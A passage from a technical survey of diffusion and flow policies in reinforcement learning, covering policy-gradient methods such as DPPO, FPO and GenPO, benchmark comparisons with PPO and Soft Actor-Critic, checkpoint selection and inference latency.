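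The mismatch can be large. Suppose the critic's π* is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. At ᾱ = 0.2, its noisy version has mean 0.22 and standard deviation 0.90, and the correct score changes by 1.25 for each unit the action moves. The critic's gradient changes by 100 per unit and points toward 0.5. A denoising step with α_k = 0.9 that used this gradient would move the action ten times the distance to 0.5, far past it, unless the sampler clipped the action. Dong and colleagues note that QSM's target is accurate only close to zero noise, and Thilges and colleagues note that this kind of regression does not guarantee the right action distribution. Errors in the critic's own gradient add to the mismatch.

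QSM's bias can be corrected when the reference is uniform. Gao and colleagues describe two methods, iDEM and DPS, that draw candidate clean actions for each noisy one, as MaxEntDP does, and average the critic's gradients at the candidates with weights exp(Q/λ). Even with its bias, QSM averaged 103% of Soft Actor-Critic's performance in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

### A value for the noisy action

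The offline counterpart of QSM is Diffusion Actor-Critic (DAC), which adds the critic's gradient at noisy actions to the cloning loss and so inherits the same error. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace that gradient. They define the value of a noisy action as the average value of the clean actions it could lead to:

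Q_noisy(s, a^k) = E[ Q(s,a^0) | a^k ]

Its gradient has a form that never differentiates the critic:

∇Q_noisy = E[ (Q(s,a^0) − Q_noisy) · ∇ log q(a^k|a^0) ]

Here q(a^k|a^0) is the Gaussian noising distribution, so the gradient of the expected Q given a^k is √ᾱ_k/(1 − ᾱ_k) times the covariance between Q and the clean action, given a^k. Following this gradient moves the noisy action towards possible clean actions with above-average Q.

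The new gradient is correct in the case where EDP's one-step estimate failed, in which +1 and −1 are equally good and the obstacle between them has a value of 0. Q is the same for both outcomes, so the covariance is zero and the gradient does not change the policy.

It still differs from the exact guidance term because it averages Q before taking the exponential. In the guidance example, where +1 is worth 1 and −1 is worth 0, it equals the gradient of Q at the predicted clean action. That gradient was close to the exact term at λ = 1 but five times too large at λ = 0.1. Selim and colleagues derive their update from π* ∝ ν exp(Q/λ), but at low temperatures it leads to a greedier policy than π*.

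The algorithm, Noisy-Space Actor-Critic (NSAC), adds the new gradient to the cloning loss and trains an ensemble of critics, lowering the target value where they disagree. NSAC estimates the averages from a few actions generated by the policy. With two samples it trained about 10% faster than DAC, and more samples helped little. Because the baseline is computed from the same samples, the two-sample estimate is on average half the true gradient, but this only rescales the guidance strength, which the user has to tune anyway. Very strong guidance made results worse.

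On the nine D4RL walking and running datasets, NSAC averaged 95.7 and DAC 92.9. The gap was wider on AntMaze, where NSAC averaged 84.3, IDQL 75.1 and DAC 68.9. NSAC scored about 78 in each of the two large mazes, while DAC scored 50 and 55, which fits the idea that errors in the guidance hurt performance most on long routes with rare rewards. On four OGBench tasks with camera input, NSAC averaged 68% and DAC 64%. On the hardest of these tasks, moving two cubes, they scored 36 and 34, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs.

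## Policy-gradient training over the denoising steps

Most of the methods described so far learn the value Q(s,a) of individual actions, and errors in that estimate can pull the policy towards bad actions. Policy-gradient methods can work with the value of the state alone. They run the current policy, compare the reward that followed each action with what the state usually yields, and make the actions that did better than usual more probable. This requires the probability of an action, which has no closed-form expression for a diffusion policy. These methods differ mainly in what they use in place of that probability.

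### The ratio in PPO

The basic policy gradient is the average of Â·∇log π(a|s) over actions the policy has just taken. To estimate the advantage Â, the algorithm subtracts V(s) from the return that followed the action. The gradient is valid only near the policy that collected the data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training robots in simulation, makes several updates on each batch of data but limits how far they can go. It computes the ratio

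r = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and maximises

min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Â )

With c = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action's probability has risen by 20% or a bad action's probability has fallen by 20%.

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, tried computing a diffusion policy's action probabilities numerically by solving the equivalent flow. This improved the policy on Hopper, but success on the Can task fell to zero, and the method needed more time and memory because the gradient passes through the whole integration. Their main method, DPPO, avoids this computation.

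### DPPO

DPPO treats each denoising step as a decision, an idea researchers had already used to tune image generators. Each decision the robot makes therefore contains an inner decision process. Its state is the pair (s, a^k), its action is the less noisy a^(k−1), and its reward is zero until denoising produces a^0. The robot then executes a^0, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the inner process restarts from fresh noise.

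Each inner decision is a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ(a^k, s) and standard deviation σ_k, so its ratio has a simple formula:

r_k = exp( (‖a^(k−1) − μ_old‖² − ‖a^(k−1) − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ_k²) )

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy in many simulations at once, and store the noisy actions as well as the final ones.
2. Estimate the advantage of each executed action chunk from the rewards and V(s).
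3. Give that advantage to every denoising step that produced the chunk, multiplied by γ_d^(k−1), where γ_d is at most 1.
4. Draw batches of single denoising steps, compute r_k for each, and update the denoiser with the clipped objective.
5. Fit V(s) to the observed returns.

Each example needs a gradient through only one pass of the denoiser, so the method avoids the long products of Jacobians that cause problems in value-gradient training. The discount γ_d gives less weight to the noisier steps. With γ_d = 0.8 and ten trained steps, the last step gets the full advantage and the first gets 13% of it. On the manipulation tasks, the choice of γ_d made little difference.

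Ren and colleagues usually start from a cloned policy and train only part of the denoising chain. With exact states as input, they clone a policy with 20 steps, then use a frozen copy of the network for the first 10 and train a second copy for the last 10. Training only 3 steps slowed learning and sometimes produced a worse final policy, but memory use grew in proportion to the number of trained steps. With camera images, they clone with 100 steps and then train a 5-step version of the faster DDIM sampler. DDIM is normally deterministic, which would leave the ratio undefined, so they add noise during training and remove it for evaluation.

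The policy also explores through the noise in the denoising steps. The usual schedule shrinks the noise level σ_k to around 0.0001 by the last step, which leaves almost no variation between attempts, so Ren and colleagues set a minimum of between 0.01 and 0.1. The minimum hardly mattered on the Can task, but on Square, where the arm fits a nut over a peg, the policy collapsed unless the minimum was about 0.1.

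The method uses a second floor of 0.1 on the standard deviation σ when computing the probability ratio between the new and old policies. Suppose a sampled value lies one standard deviation above the old mean, and an update raises the mean by 0.01. With σ = 0.1 the ratio is 1.10. With σ = 0.001 it is e^−40, because the new mean is nine standard deviations past the sample. The floor prevents such extreme ratios, but when the sampling noise is below 0.1, the ratio is no longer exact for the distribution that produced the data.

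When noise is added at every step, the remaining steps pull the action back towards the demonstrated ones, so the robot explores variations on demonstrated movements. When Ren and colleagues added noise only after the last step, learning on the Can and Square tasks was slower. On one furniture task, though, a Gaussian policy with less structured noise did slightly better, and they suspect that exploring this close to the data can also be a handicap.

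### Manipulation and transfer to a physical robot

On four Robomimic tasks, Ren and colleagues compared DPPO with Diffusion-QL, IDQL, DIPO, QSM and two forms of weighted regression, all starting from the same cloned policies. Several of these methods lost performance as soon as fine-tuning began, probably because their critics misjudged the cloned policy's actions. With a reward of 1 only for success, they often did not recover. DPPO's lead was largest on Transport, a long two-arm task, where it passed 90% success. A Gaussian policy trained from camera images on the same task started at 0% and stayed there.

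"Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization" also tested transfer to hardware on One-leg, a task from the FurnitureBench assembly benchmark in which a robot attaches a leg to a tabletop. A diffusion policy cloned from 50 simulated demonstrations and then trained with DPPO in simulation succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on a physical arm, with no real training data. A Gaussian policy trained the same way reached 88% success in simulation but moved jerkily on the robot and failed all 20 attempts. Adding a penalty for straying from the cloned policy raised the Gaussian policy's real success rate to 50% but lowered its simulated rate to 53%. This is one task with 20 trials per policy, but the difference between 16 successes and none is too large to be chance.

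### A ratio made from the matching loss

DPPO computes its ratio for one denoising path rather than for the action. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025) object in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* that this multiplies the number of decisions by the number of denoising steps, typically 10 to 50, which makes it harder to tell which decision earned the reward. They also object that it makes the starting noise part of the observed state and restricts training to samplers that add noise.

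Their method, Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), treats the action as a whole. For an action a that the robot has taken, it draws a few pairs of time and noise, mixes each with the action, and computes the ordinary flow-matching loss. Write L_θ(a) for the average over the pairs. FPO keeps PPO's objective and replaces the ratio with

r̂ = exp( L_old(a) − L_θ(a) )

using the same pairs for both networks. If the loss on an action falls from 1.00 to 0.95, the ratio is 1.05. Any sampler can generate the actions, and the algorithm does not store the denoising path.

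The justification is the bound that diffusion models train on. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the loss equals a constant minus a lower bound on log π(a|s). Write D for the gap between the bound and the true value. Then

r̂ = [π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] · exp(D_old − D_θ)

Training on a good action raises r̂ by making the action more probable, by tightening the bound on its log-probability, or both. McAllister and colleagues consider both effects useful. *DiPOD* (2026) points out that the bound and the log-probability rise by the same amount only when the bound is tight.

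Estimating the ratio from few pairs also biases it upwards. If one pair gives a loss difference of 0.5 and another gives −0.5, the correct ratio is 1, but the average of the two ratios is 1.13. The gradient of each pair's loss is still correct on average, so the error affects the size of the update more than its direction.

On ten tasks adapted from the DeepMind Control Suite, FPO averaged 759 with eight pairs per action and 692 with one. DPPO averaged 653, and PPO with a Gaussian policy averaged 668. The standard errors were between 45 and 84, so FPO's lead over both baselines on eight of the ten tasks is more convincing than the averages. FPO's average fell to 526 when the clipping limit c rose from 0.05 to 0.2.

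### Negative advantages

When an action has a negative advantage, the FPO objective improves as the matching loss rises. This loss is a squared error with no upper limit, so the network can raise it by predicting a velocity that is far from correct. That loosens the bound without making the action less probable in a controlled way. GeMPO's negative weights cause the same problem.

Clipping slows the rise in the loss but does not stop it. With c = 0.05, the objective stops rewarding a higher loss on an action once that loss has risen by about 0.05. But the next round starts from the raised loss, so training on similar actions can raise it again.

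Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, found that FPO often got stuck or collapsed when training simulated walking robots from scratch, whatever settings they tried. Their revision, FPO++, makes two changes. It computes and clips a separate ratio for each pair, so an outlier no longer decides whether the whole action counts. For negative advantages it also replaces clipping with a penalty:

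r̂·Â − |Â|·(r̂ − 1)²/(2c)

With Â = −1, this is highest at r̂ = 1 − c. The penalty pulls back a ratio that has fallen too far, whereas clipping leaves it there. In Yi and colleagues' tests, removing either change lowered the returns on all four robots. Policies trained with FPO++ also walked and followed recorded motions on two physical humanoids.

In the FLOWRL benchmark, however, Gao and colleagues still saw FPO++ collapse occasionally on Isaac Lab tasks. They traced the collapses to samples with negative advantages, where combining the clipped objective with this ratio creates an unbounded problem. The penalty should prevent this, but its pull fades when a ratio gets very small, because the gradient with respect to the loss is multiplied by r̂. With c = 0.05, the pull at r̂ = 0.5 is 4.5 times as strong as the initial push that raised the loss, but at r̂ = 0.001 it is only 2% as strong.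 A few large jumps in the loss could therefore leave the penalty too weak to reverse them, which may explain the remaining collapses.

The penalty can also hinder learning. On Robomimic's Lift task, starting from an untrained action network with a reward only for success, FPO++ succeeded 73% of the time with ordinary clipping and 7% with the penalty. Yi and colleagues think the penalty kept the policy too close to its random starting point. With a denser reward, the success rates were 81% and 28%, and the policy trained with the penalty learned to grasp the object and hover, earning reward without finishing the lift. Yi and colleagues recommend the penalty only for dense rewards that closely match the task, such as those for walking. *Positive-Only Drifting Policy Optimization* (2026) drops the ratio and trains with a regression loss weighted by the advantage.

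### Ways to get an exact probability

*GenPO* (2025) keeps PPO's true ratio by changing the generator so that each action comes from exactly one starting noise. It updates two noise vectors in turn, each using the other, so that every update can be reversed exactly. The change-of-variables rule then gives the density of the output.

The two vectors together have twice as many numbers as the action, so GenPO trains in a doubled "dummy" action space, generating fourteen numbers for the arm's seven. The policy could then waste effort exploring differences between the two halves, which don't affect the robot, so a mixing step keeps the halves close together. The change-of-variables rule also requires the determinant of a Jacobian, and Gao and colleagues found that computing it made training take much more computation than ordinary PPO. PolicyFlow, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement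 Learning* (2026) describes, estimates the rule's correction by multiplying the Jacobian by random vectors, which takes less computation but adds noise to the ratio.

*Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* draws an action a₀ from a reference policy, which can be any model that generates samples, and then moves it to a final action a with a small learned Gaussian step. PPO trains only that step, so it uses the conditional probability p(a | a₀), which has a simple Gaussian formula, and needs neither the policy's full density nor a chain of ratios. The improved policy can serve as the next reference, so successive rounds of improvement resemble successive denoising steps. Each round solves a problem about as long as the original one, while DPPO multiplies the length by the number of denoising steps it trains. One round can improve the policy only as much as a single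 Gaussian step allows.

NCDPO, from *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025), also removes the inner process, which restores the decision process to its original length. According to Murphy, it fixes the random draws of all the denoising steps, which makes the chain one deep network, and backpropagates through it. The gradient therefore has to pass through every denoising step again.

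### Which step deserves the credit

The environment's reward arrives only after the last denoising step, so DPPO gives every step the same advantage, apart from the fixed discount. In the two-action example, let action +1 have reward 1 and action −1 have reward 0, so the state's value is 0.5. Suppose a path starts from pure noise, reaches 0.5 at ᾱ = 0.2, drops to −0.1 at ᾱ = 0.8 and still ends at +1. The chance of ending at +1 goes from 50% to 64%, then to 29%, then to 100%. DPPO gives all three steps an advantage of +0.5 before the discount, so it reinforces the middle step even though that step made +1 less likely.

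The gradient is still correct on average over many paths, because the same kind of step will more often lead to −1 and receive a negative advantage. But the average needs more data. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, reduce this noise by learning V_k(s, a^k), the average value of the clean actions that a partly denoised action could lead to, which NSAC also uses. They credit each step with the change it makes in that value:

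A_k = V_(k−1)(s, a^(k−1)) − V_k(s, a^k)

In the example, the three steps earn +0.14, −0.35 and +0.71, which add up to the same 0.5.

The proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged has two parts. First, the gradient of a step's log-probability averages to zero, so subtracting any quantity fixed before the step, such as V_k, doesn't change the average gradient. The advantage can therefore be replaced with Q(s, a^0) − V_k, which is the sum of the changes made by this step and all later ones. Second, the later changes average to zero whatever this step did, because V is already the expected outcome, so only the step's own change remains.

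DIA trains an ensemble of critics for Q(s,a) and a network for V_k that learns to predict their average from each noisy action in the chain. It rescales the step-level credit to match the spread of the ordinary advantage, then adds half of it to that advantage. With perfect value estimates, both terms move the policy in the same direction on average, so adding the credit changes the size and noise of the update but not its average direction. DIA reintroduces a critic over actions, which DPPO had avoided, but the ordinary advantage still ties the update to observed rewards.

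Sohal and colleagues fine-tuned the same cloned policies with both methods, entirely in simulation:

| Task | Score | DPPO | DIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Square | Return (success) | 287 (98%) | 302 (98%) |
| Robomimic Transport | Return (success) | 356 (90%) | 439 (91%) |
| FurnitureBench One-leg | Return (success) | 203 (79%) | 227 (82%) |
| FurnitureBench Lamp | Return (success) | 447 (35%) | 538 (47%) |
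| Franka Kitchen, Complete | Subtasks out of 4 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Franka Kitchen, Partial | Subtasks out of 4 | 3.30 | 3.79 |
| Franka Kitchen, Mixed | Subtasks out of 4 | 3.00 | 3.71 |
| D3IL Avoid, M1 | Return | 94.5 | 99.4 |

On Robomimic, the robot earns a reward at every step after it succeeds, so a higher return with equal success means finishing sooner. On Transport, the median time to finish fell by 21%. In Avoid, a small task from the D3IL benchmark, an arm steers between six obstacles. DIA found shorter routes there, while DPPO stayed close to the routes of the behavior-cloned policy.

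In the Mixed version of Kitchen, no demonstration contains all four subtasks in one run. DIA completed all four in 69% of attempts, while DPPO and the cloned policy never did. This shows that fine-tuning can join pieces of behaviour that no demonstrator combined. However, the kitchen starts in the same arrangement every time, and only sensor noise varies between attempts, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would perform in a rearranged kitchen.

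Three control experiments on Transport support the explanation. Replacing the step-level credit with random numbers of the same size gave a score of 299 during training, compared with 318 for DPPO and 375 for DIA. Training V_k on observed returns, which include the randomness of everything that happens later, gave 332. Treating the denoising steps and the robot's steps as one long chain gave 235, because rewards then had to travel back through many more steps. DIA takes 2 to 5% more time per round than DPPO.

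Ren and colleagues had tried a similar change, replacing V(s) with a value estimate that also took the nearly finished action as input. This improved results on Hopper but worsened them on the three harder tasks they tested. DIA keeps V(s) for the ordinary advantage and uses the action-dependent estimate only to divide credit among the denoising steps of a chain, which may be why it succeeds on similar tasks.

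### Why this family suits cloned policies

Policy gradients can improve a diffusion policy that has been trained on demonstrations. The cloned policy already succeeds sometimes, so even a reward of 1 for success gives the algorithm something to reinforce. DPPO and FPO do not need the demonstrations again during fine-tuning. They also do not need a critic that rates unfamiliar actions, which is hard to learn when each action chunk contains dozens of numbers. The advantage mostly disappears when training from scratch, where Ren and colleagues found that DPPO explored no better than a Gaussian policy.

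The quality of the cloned policy matters a great deal, especially for DPPO. On the Can manipulation task, Yi and colleagues started from a flow policy that succeeded 71% of the time from zero starting noise but only 10% of the time from random noise, which is what exploration uses. DPPO, which adds more noise at every denoising step, rarely received a reward and failed to learn, while FPO++ improved the policy. DPPO also worked when it started from a better policy, which succeeded 64% of the time from random noise. FPO++ also learned faster on the other manipulation tasks, using ordinary clipping for all samples. Even plain FPO was fairly stable on these tasks, perhaps because the cloned policy gave it a good starting point.

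The main drawback is that training needs a lot of experience, because PPO discards each batch after a few updates. With Sohal and colleagues' settings, fine-tuning on the Can task uses about 12 million steps, or a week of continuous arm movement at 20 steps a second. That is practical only in parallel simulation. On a physical robot, noise steering with DSRL needs far less experience.

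## Training stability and performance compared with simpler policies

Papers that introduce a diffusion method usually run their own baselines or copy existing results, so networks, settings and tuning effort differ from paper to paper. Two studies from 2026 ran several diffusion methods and some simpler policies on a shared set of tasks. They agree on much but disagree on whether a diffusion policy beats PPO with a Gaussian policy.

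### Two benchmarks

In the FLOWRL benchmark, Gao and colleagues trained five off-policy diffusion methods, which learn from stored past experience, on six Gym-MuJoCo tasks. Each method trained on a million steps from a single environment, and each result averages ten training runs. SDAC and DPMD, which weight training examples by value, performed best overall and beat Soft Actor-Critic. However, no diffusion method won on every task, and Soft Actor-Critic was competitive on most of them. QSM and QVPO scored lower and trained unstably. Soft Actor-Critic also used a slightly smaller policy network, with two hidden layers, while most of the diffusion policies had three.

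On-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, were tested on four Isaac Lab tasks: Ant, Humanoid, and flat-ground walking with the four-legged ANYmal-D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Each run used 4,096 parallel environments and 200 million steps. PPO gave the best and most stable returns overall. GenPO and FPO++ did reasonably well, though FPO++ occasionally collapsed, as described in the previous section.

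Choi and colleagues compared diffusion policies with simpler ones on 12 Isaac Lab tasks, using 1,024 parallel environments and five runs per method. DIPO, QVPO, GenPO and DACER represented four families of diffusion method, and the simpler methods were PPO, Soft Actor-Critic, TD3 and DDPG, an older relative of TD3. GenPO had the best average rank, 1.67, and PPO came next with 1.83. DIPO followed at 4.08, ahead of Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 at 5.08. DACER came last at 6.58 and failed to converge on most tasks. The table gives final rewards on six of the tasks.

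| Task | PPO | GenPO | DIPO | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 99 | 130 | 81 | 76 |
| Humanoid | 153 | 127 | 68 | 31 |
| ANYmal-D, flat ground | 3.4 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Unitree G1, rough ground | 10.4 | 17.2 | −4.1 | −7.8 |
| Unitree H1, rough ground | 3.7 | 16.0 | −4.7 | −9.0 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 17.9 | 8.8 | −1.7 | 0.3 |

GenPO leads in average rank, but by a total of only two places across all 12 tasks. It beat PPO on seven tasks and lost on five, and a split at least that uneven would occur 77% of the time if each task were a coin toss. Some of GenPO's wins are large, especially on rough ground, but PPO scored twice as much as GenPO on Cassie, a two-legged robot.

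### Why the studies may disagree about PPO

The choice of tasks partly explains the difference in results. FLOWRL included no rough-ground tasks, on which GenPO won by wide margins for three of four robots. But the studies share three tasks: Ant, Humanoid and ANYmal-D on flat ground. Choi and colleagues still found GenPO ahead on two of them.

Another difference is the number of parallel environments. Choi and colleagues varied it on Ant:

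| Parallel environments | PPO | GenPO | DIPO | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 44.7 | 15.4 |
| 64 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 70.0 | 57.2 |
| 256 | 68.5 | 120.6 | 73.8 | 61.3 |
| 1,024 | 100.9 | 128.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |

On one task, PPO's reward rose by 47% between 256 and 1,024 environments, while GenPO's rose by 6%. If that trend continued, PPO could have caught up by 4,096 environments, the number used in FLOWRL, but this is an extrapolation from that task alone. On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot on rough ground, PPO's reward doubled over the same range, but GenPO's rose by more points, which widened its lead.

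When the number of environments was cut from 1,024 to 8, both PPO and GenPO lost about 96% of their reward on Ant, so the weakness comes from learning on fresh data and has little to do with diffusion. With the settings used on Ant, each update uses 16 steps from every environment, or 16,384 examples with 1,024 environments and 128 with 8. All else being equal, the smaller batch makes the gradient about 11 times noisier. DIPO, which reuses old data, kept more than half of its reward on Ant. But on the Go2, its reward fell from 9.6 to 2.5, and no method learned reliably with 8 environments.

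Adding parallel environments can make an off-policy method perform worse. DDPG's reward on the Go2 fell from 10.2 with 64 environments to 1.2 with 1,024. The original *GenPO* paper attributes this to the stored data changing faster than the policy can follow, and describes diffusion policies as especially slow to adapt. According to *FastDSAC* (2026), massively parallel simulation also encourages large batches and more updates per unit of data, which can destabilise value learning and reduce a network's ability to keep learning. These problems also affect Gaussian policies, which helps to explain why Soft Actor-Critic is a strong baseline in FLOWRL, which uses a single environment, but a weak one in Choi and colleagues' study. The same may be true of DACER, which kept up with Soft Actor-Critic on several tasks in FLOWRL.

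The studies also tuned their methods differently. Choi and colleagues shared the general settings between methods and kept each method's own settings fixed across all 12 tasks. This tests how well a method works without tuning for each task. It puts QVPO at a disadvantage because QVPO's training weights grow with the reward, and a good policy scores about 5 on Cartpole but about 300 on the Spot robot.

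FLOWRL kept PPO's bonus for randomness but switched off GenPO's, although the GenPO paper found that the bonus raised returns. It also trained GenPO in batches of 6,144 examples instead of 24,576 because GenPO needs so much memory. Not all the settings favoured PPO, since GenPO adjusted its learning rate during training while PPO's stayed fixed.

Familiarity with a method may also affect the results. In each study, the diffusion methods that did best were ones that some of its authors had helped to invent. Shutong Ding and Ye Shi worked on both GenPO and Choi and colleagues' review, and Tianyi Chen and Bo Dai worked on both FLOWRL and the paper that introduced SDAC and DPMD. This need not be bias, since people usually get better results from a method they know well.

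PPO's scores give an idea of how much the setup matters. The *GenPO* paper reports PPO scores of 147 on Ant and 197 on Humanoid, both higher than the 130 and 127 that GenPO itself scored in Choi and colleagues' study.

*GenPO++*, a June 2026 successor to GenPO from an overlapping team, computes exact action probabilities without doubling the action space. The paper reports higher returns than PPO on eight Isaac Lab tasks, four of them on rough ground. FPO varied widely between runs and often collapsed. Training on Humanoid took 13 minutes with PPO, 21 with GenPO++, 72 with FPO and 132 with the original GenPO.

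The papers in which an on-policy diffusion method beats PPO on Isaac Lab have overlapping authors, and PPO did better in the one comparison from a separate group. GenPO's advantage on rough ground is large enough to deserve an independent test. Until then, PPO is the safer first choice in large-scale simulation, and it trains much faster than GenPO.

### Denoising steps, action dimensions and networks

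More denoising steps do not help every training method. Choi and colleagues varied K on Ant:

| Denoising steps K | DIPO | QVPO | DACER | GenPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 15 | 3.7 | 124 |
| 10 | 68 | 19 | 3.4 | 123 |
| 20 | 70 | 28 | 3.1 | 87 |
| 50 | 71 | 25 | 2.9 | 35 |

DIPO and QVPO train one denoising step at a time, so a longer chain does not complicate their gradients. GenPO and DACER send gradients through the whole chain. GenPO's fall from 124 to 35 is far larger than the spread between runs, which was at most 17. DIPO's rise of 11 points is smaller than its spread at K = 5, but it reached 81 with 100 steps, its setting in the main comparison, which fits the upward trend. DACER did not learn the task at any step count, so its slight decline in this table is weak evidence that longer chains hurt it.

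FLOWRL provides better evidence on DACER, from four Gym-MuJoCo tasks where DACER did learn. Its performance worsened beyond five denoising steps, while QSM and SDAC improved steadily from 2 steps to 50. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite for Diffusion-QL, which also backpropagates through the denoising chain. A likely reason is that Diffusion-QL's cloning term trains every denoising step directly on recorded actions, while online DACER learns only from the critic's gradient.

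Methods that weight examples by value have trouble with high-dimensional actions. Gao and colleagues compared SDAC, QSM and DACER with Soft Actor-Critic on five DeepMind Control Suite tasks, ranging from balancing a pole, which has one action dimension, to making a humanoid walk, which has 21. QSM and DACER stayed competitive, but SDAC, which uses value weighting, fell well behind as the number of dimensions grew.

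SDAC draws 500 candidate actions and weights them by the critic's values, but good candidates become rarer as actions contain more numbers. For a rough calculation, suppose the candidates spread evenly over the allowed range, and an action is good only if every one of its numbers lies in the better half of its range. With six numbers, about 8 of the 500 candidates are good. With twelve, one candidate in 4,096 is good, so most sets of 500 contain none, and with 21 it is one in two million. The critic's gradient, which QSM and DACER use, indicates how to adjust all 21 numbers at once.

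The five tasks differ in difficulty as well as in dimension, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. The source of the candidates also matters. Ma and colleagues tested exponential weighting with candidates drawn from the current policy, and it roughly matched Soft Actor-Critic on Gym's Humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions.

The network can matter as much as the algorithm. On four of the hardest control-suite tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the plain feed-forward network in QSM and DACER with SimBa, an architecture with normalisation layers and shortcut connections. Both methods improved greatly, including on tasks they had barely learned before. This matches what Pan and colleagues found for policies trained by behaviour cloning, and it weakens any claim that a diffusion policy outperforms a Gaussian one if the Gaussian policy used an older network. Switching from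 a cosine to a linear noise schedule made little difference to QSM, SDAC or DACER.

### Offline results and the choice of checkpoint

Diffusion policies look stronger in offline learning. Gao and colleagues reran three diffusion methods on the nine D4RL walking and running datasets and scored the last saved checkpoint of each policy. Diffusion-QL averaged 85.9, DAC 93.9 and BDPO 95.2, compared with 77.0 for IQL, which uses a Gaussian policy. The gap was widest on some of the medium-quality datasets. On halfcheetah-medium, for example, BDPO scored 71.2 and IQL 47.4.

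FLOWRL's nine IQL scores match, to the decimal, those that Wang and colleagues quoted in 2022, so they were probably copied rather than rerun. IQL also dates from 2021, and the comparison leaves out ReBRAC, a stronger non-diffusion baseline that came close to the best flow methods in one of the OGBench comparisons above. The results therefore show that diffusion policies beat IQL here, but not that they beat the best simple policy.

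Scores also depend on which checkpoint researchers evaluate. Three figures exist for Diffusion-QL on hopper-medium:

| How the checkpoint was chosen | hopper-medium | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in trials in the environment | 96.6 | 89.3 |
| Second- or third-lowest cloning loss | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Last checkpoint, in FLOWRL | 80.4 | 85.9 |

Wang and colleagues reported results for policies chosen by cloning loss and for policies chosen by trials in the environment. Their main results use the cloning loss, which can be computed without interacting with the environment. Choosing by trials gives a higher score, but it uses information that an offline learner is not supposed to have.

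The third figure, 80.4, comes with a spread of 15.7, which suggests that a user who trains Diffusion-QL once and keeps the last checkpoint could score anywhere from about 65 to 95. Wang and colleagues' ± 4.6 for the 90.5 is a standard error over 50 attempts, while the 15.7 appears to be a standard deviation between training runs, so the two are probably not directly comparable. Chance and the new code may also explain part of the drop from 90.5 to 80.4. The 6-point gap between the first two figures is cleaner evidence, because both come from the same paper and the same algorithm.

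Trials in the environment have at least as large an effect where rewards are rare, raising Diffusion-QL's average on the AntMaze tasks from 69.6 to 75.4. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 79.2 for its own method without such trials and 86.7 with them. Its lead over Diffusion-QL is therefore about 10 points without trials and 11 with them. Comparing its higher score with Diffusion-QL's lower one would have made the lead 17.

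### What stable training means

When researchers say that diffusion models train stably, they usually mean training on a fixed dataset. Generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, train two networks against each other, and this training can break down. A diffusion policy trained to imitate recorded actions has no opposing network. Its loss is an ordinary squared error, and its data stay the same throughout training. Pan and colleagues found that policies with about the same error on held-out demonstrations can succeed at different rates, so a smoothly falling loss does not guarantee a good policy.

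When a policy is trained with a critic, the denoiser's target changes as the critic's values change. In the example of the two grips on the can, the best policy at λ = 0.1 chooses the right grip 40% of the time. If the critic's values for the two grips swap after another round of training, that drops to 8%. At λ = 0.02, it drops from 97% to 0.2%. A denoiser that had learned the old target perfectly would now be wrong, and its denoising loss would not have shown in advance that this would happen.

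The policy also influences the critic, because the critic's training targets depend on the policy's actions. If the policy has moved towards an action that the critic overrates, the next targets include the inflated value. In online learning, the policy also determines which data are collected next. Neither effect occurs in behaviour cloning, and a more accurate generative model does not prevent them.

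Wang and colleagues report that Diffusion-QL usually trains quite stably, except on AntMaze, where rewards are rare and the recorded data contain few good routes. Much of that stability probably comes from the cloning term, which keeps the policy close to a fixed dataset. They stop training when the cloning loss rises, but that loss measures how closely the policy matches the data, not how much reward it earns. No metric available offline identifies the best checkpoint, so the score depends heavily on the method of choosing one.

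Methods without an action-value critic can also be unstable, as FPO's collapses show. The regression loss used in behavior cloning keeps training stable only while training lowers the loss, but FPO raises it on actions that did badly.

How an algorithm picks the next action for the critic's target can matter more than the type of policy. The Q-ensembles paper tested a rule that samples several next actions and puts the highest of their values into the target. With the same diffusion policy, this rule raised scores on the two large AntMaze mazes from 22 to 81 and from 27 to 76. It probably helps because the value of a rare success then spreads back through the maze more quickly.

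Choosing the sampled action that the critic rates highest can inflate the critic's training target. Suppose ten sampled actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 0.15 too high on average, compared with 0.06 for the higher of two. According to *Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning via Q-weighted Variational Policy Optimization*, diffusion policies make this worse because their samples vary a lot. For online learning, the paper recommends choosing among fewer samples when computing the critic's target than when acting.

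## Inference latency and how it is reduced

A diffusion policy runs its denoiser K times per decision, whereas a Gaussian policy runs its network once. Best-of-N sampling raises this to K × N denoiser evaluations, although a GPU can denoise all N samples in one batch. Training also requires this repeated denoising, because the critic's target needs newly generated next actions. With K = 10, ten candidates per state and a batch of 256 transitions, one critic update takes 25,600 denoiser evaluations, compared with 256 network evaluations for a Gaussian policy with one sample per state.

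On a robot, the extra passes delay the action. Suppose one pass takes 10 ms and the controller needs a new command every 20 ms (50 Hz). Ten denoising steps take 100 ms, or five control periods, so the robot acts on an observation at least 100 ms old. A policy that generates one action at a time cannot keep up, but one that generates chunks of 16 actions can, because each chunk lasts 320 ms and the next takes only 100 ms to compute.

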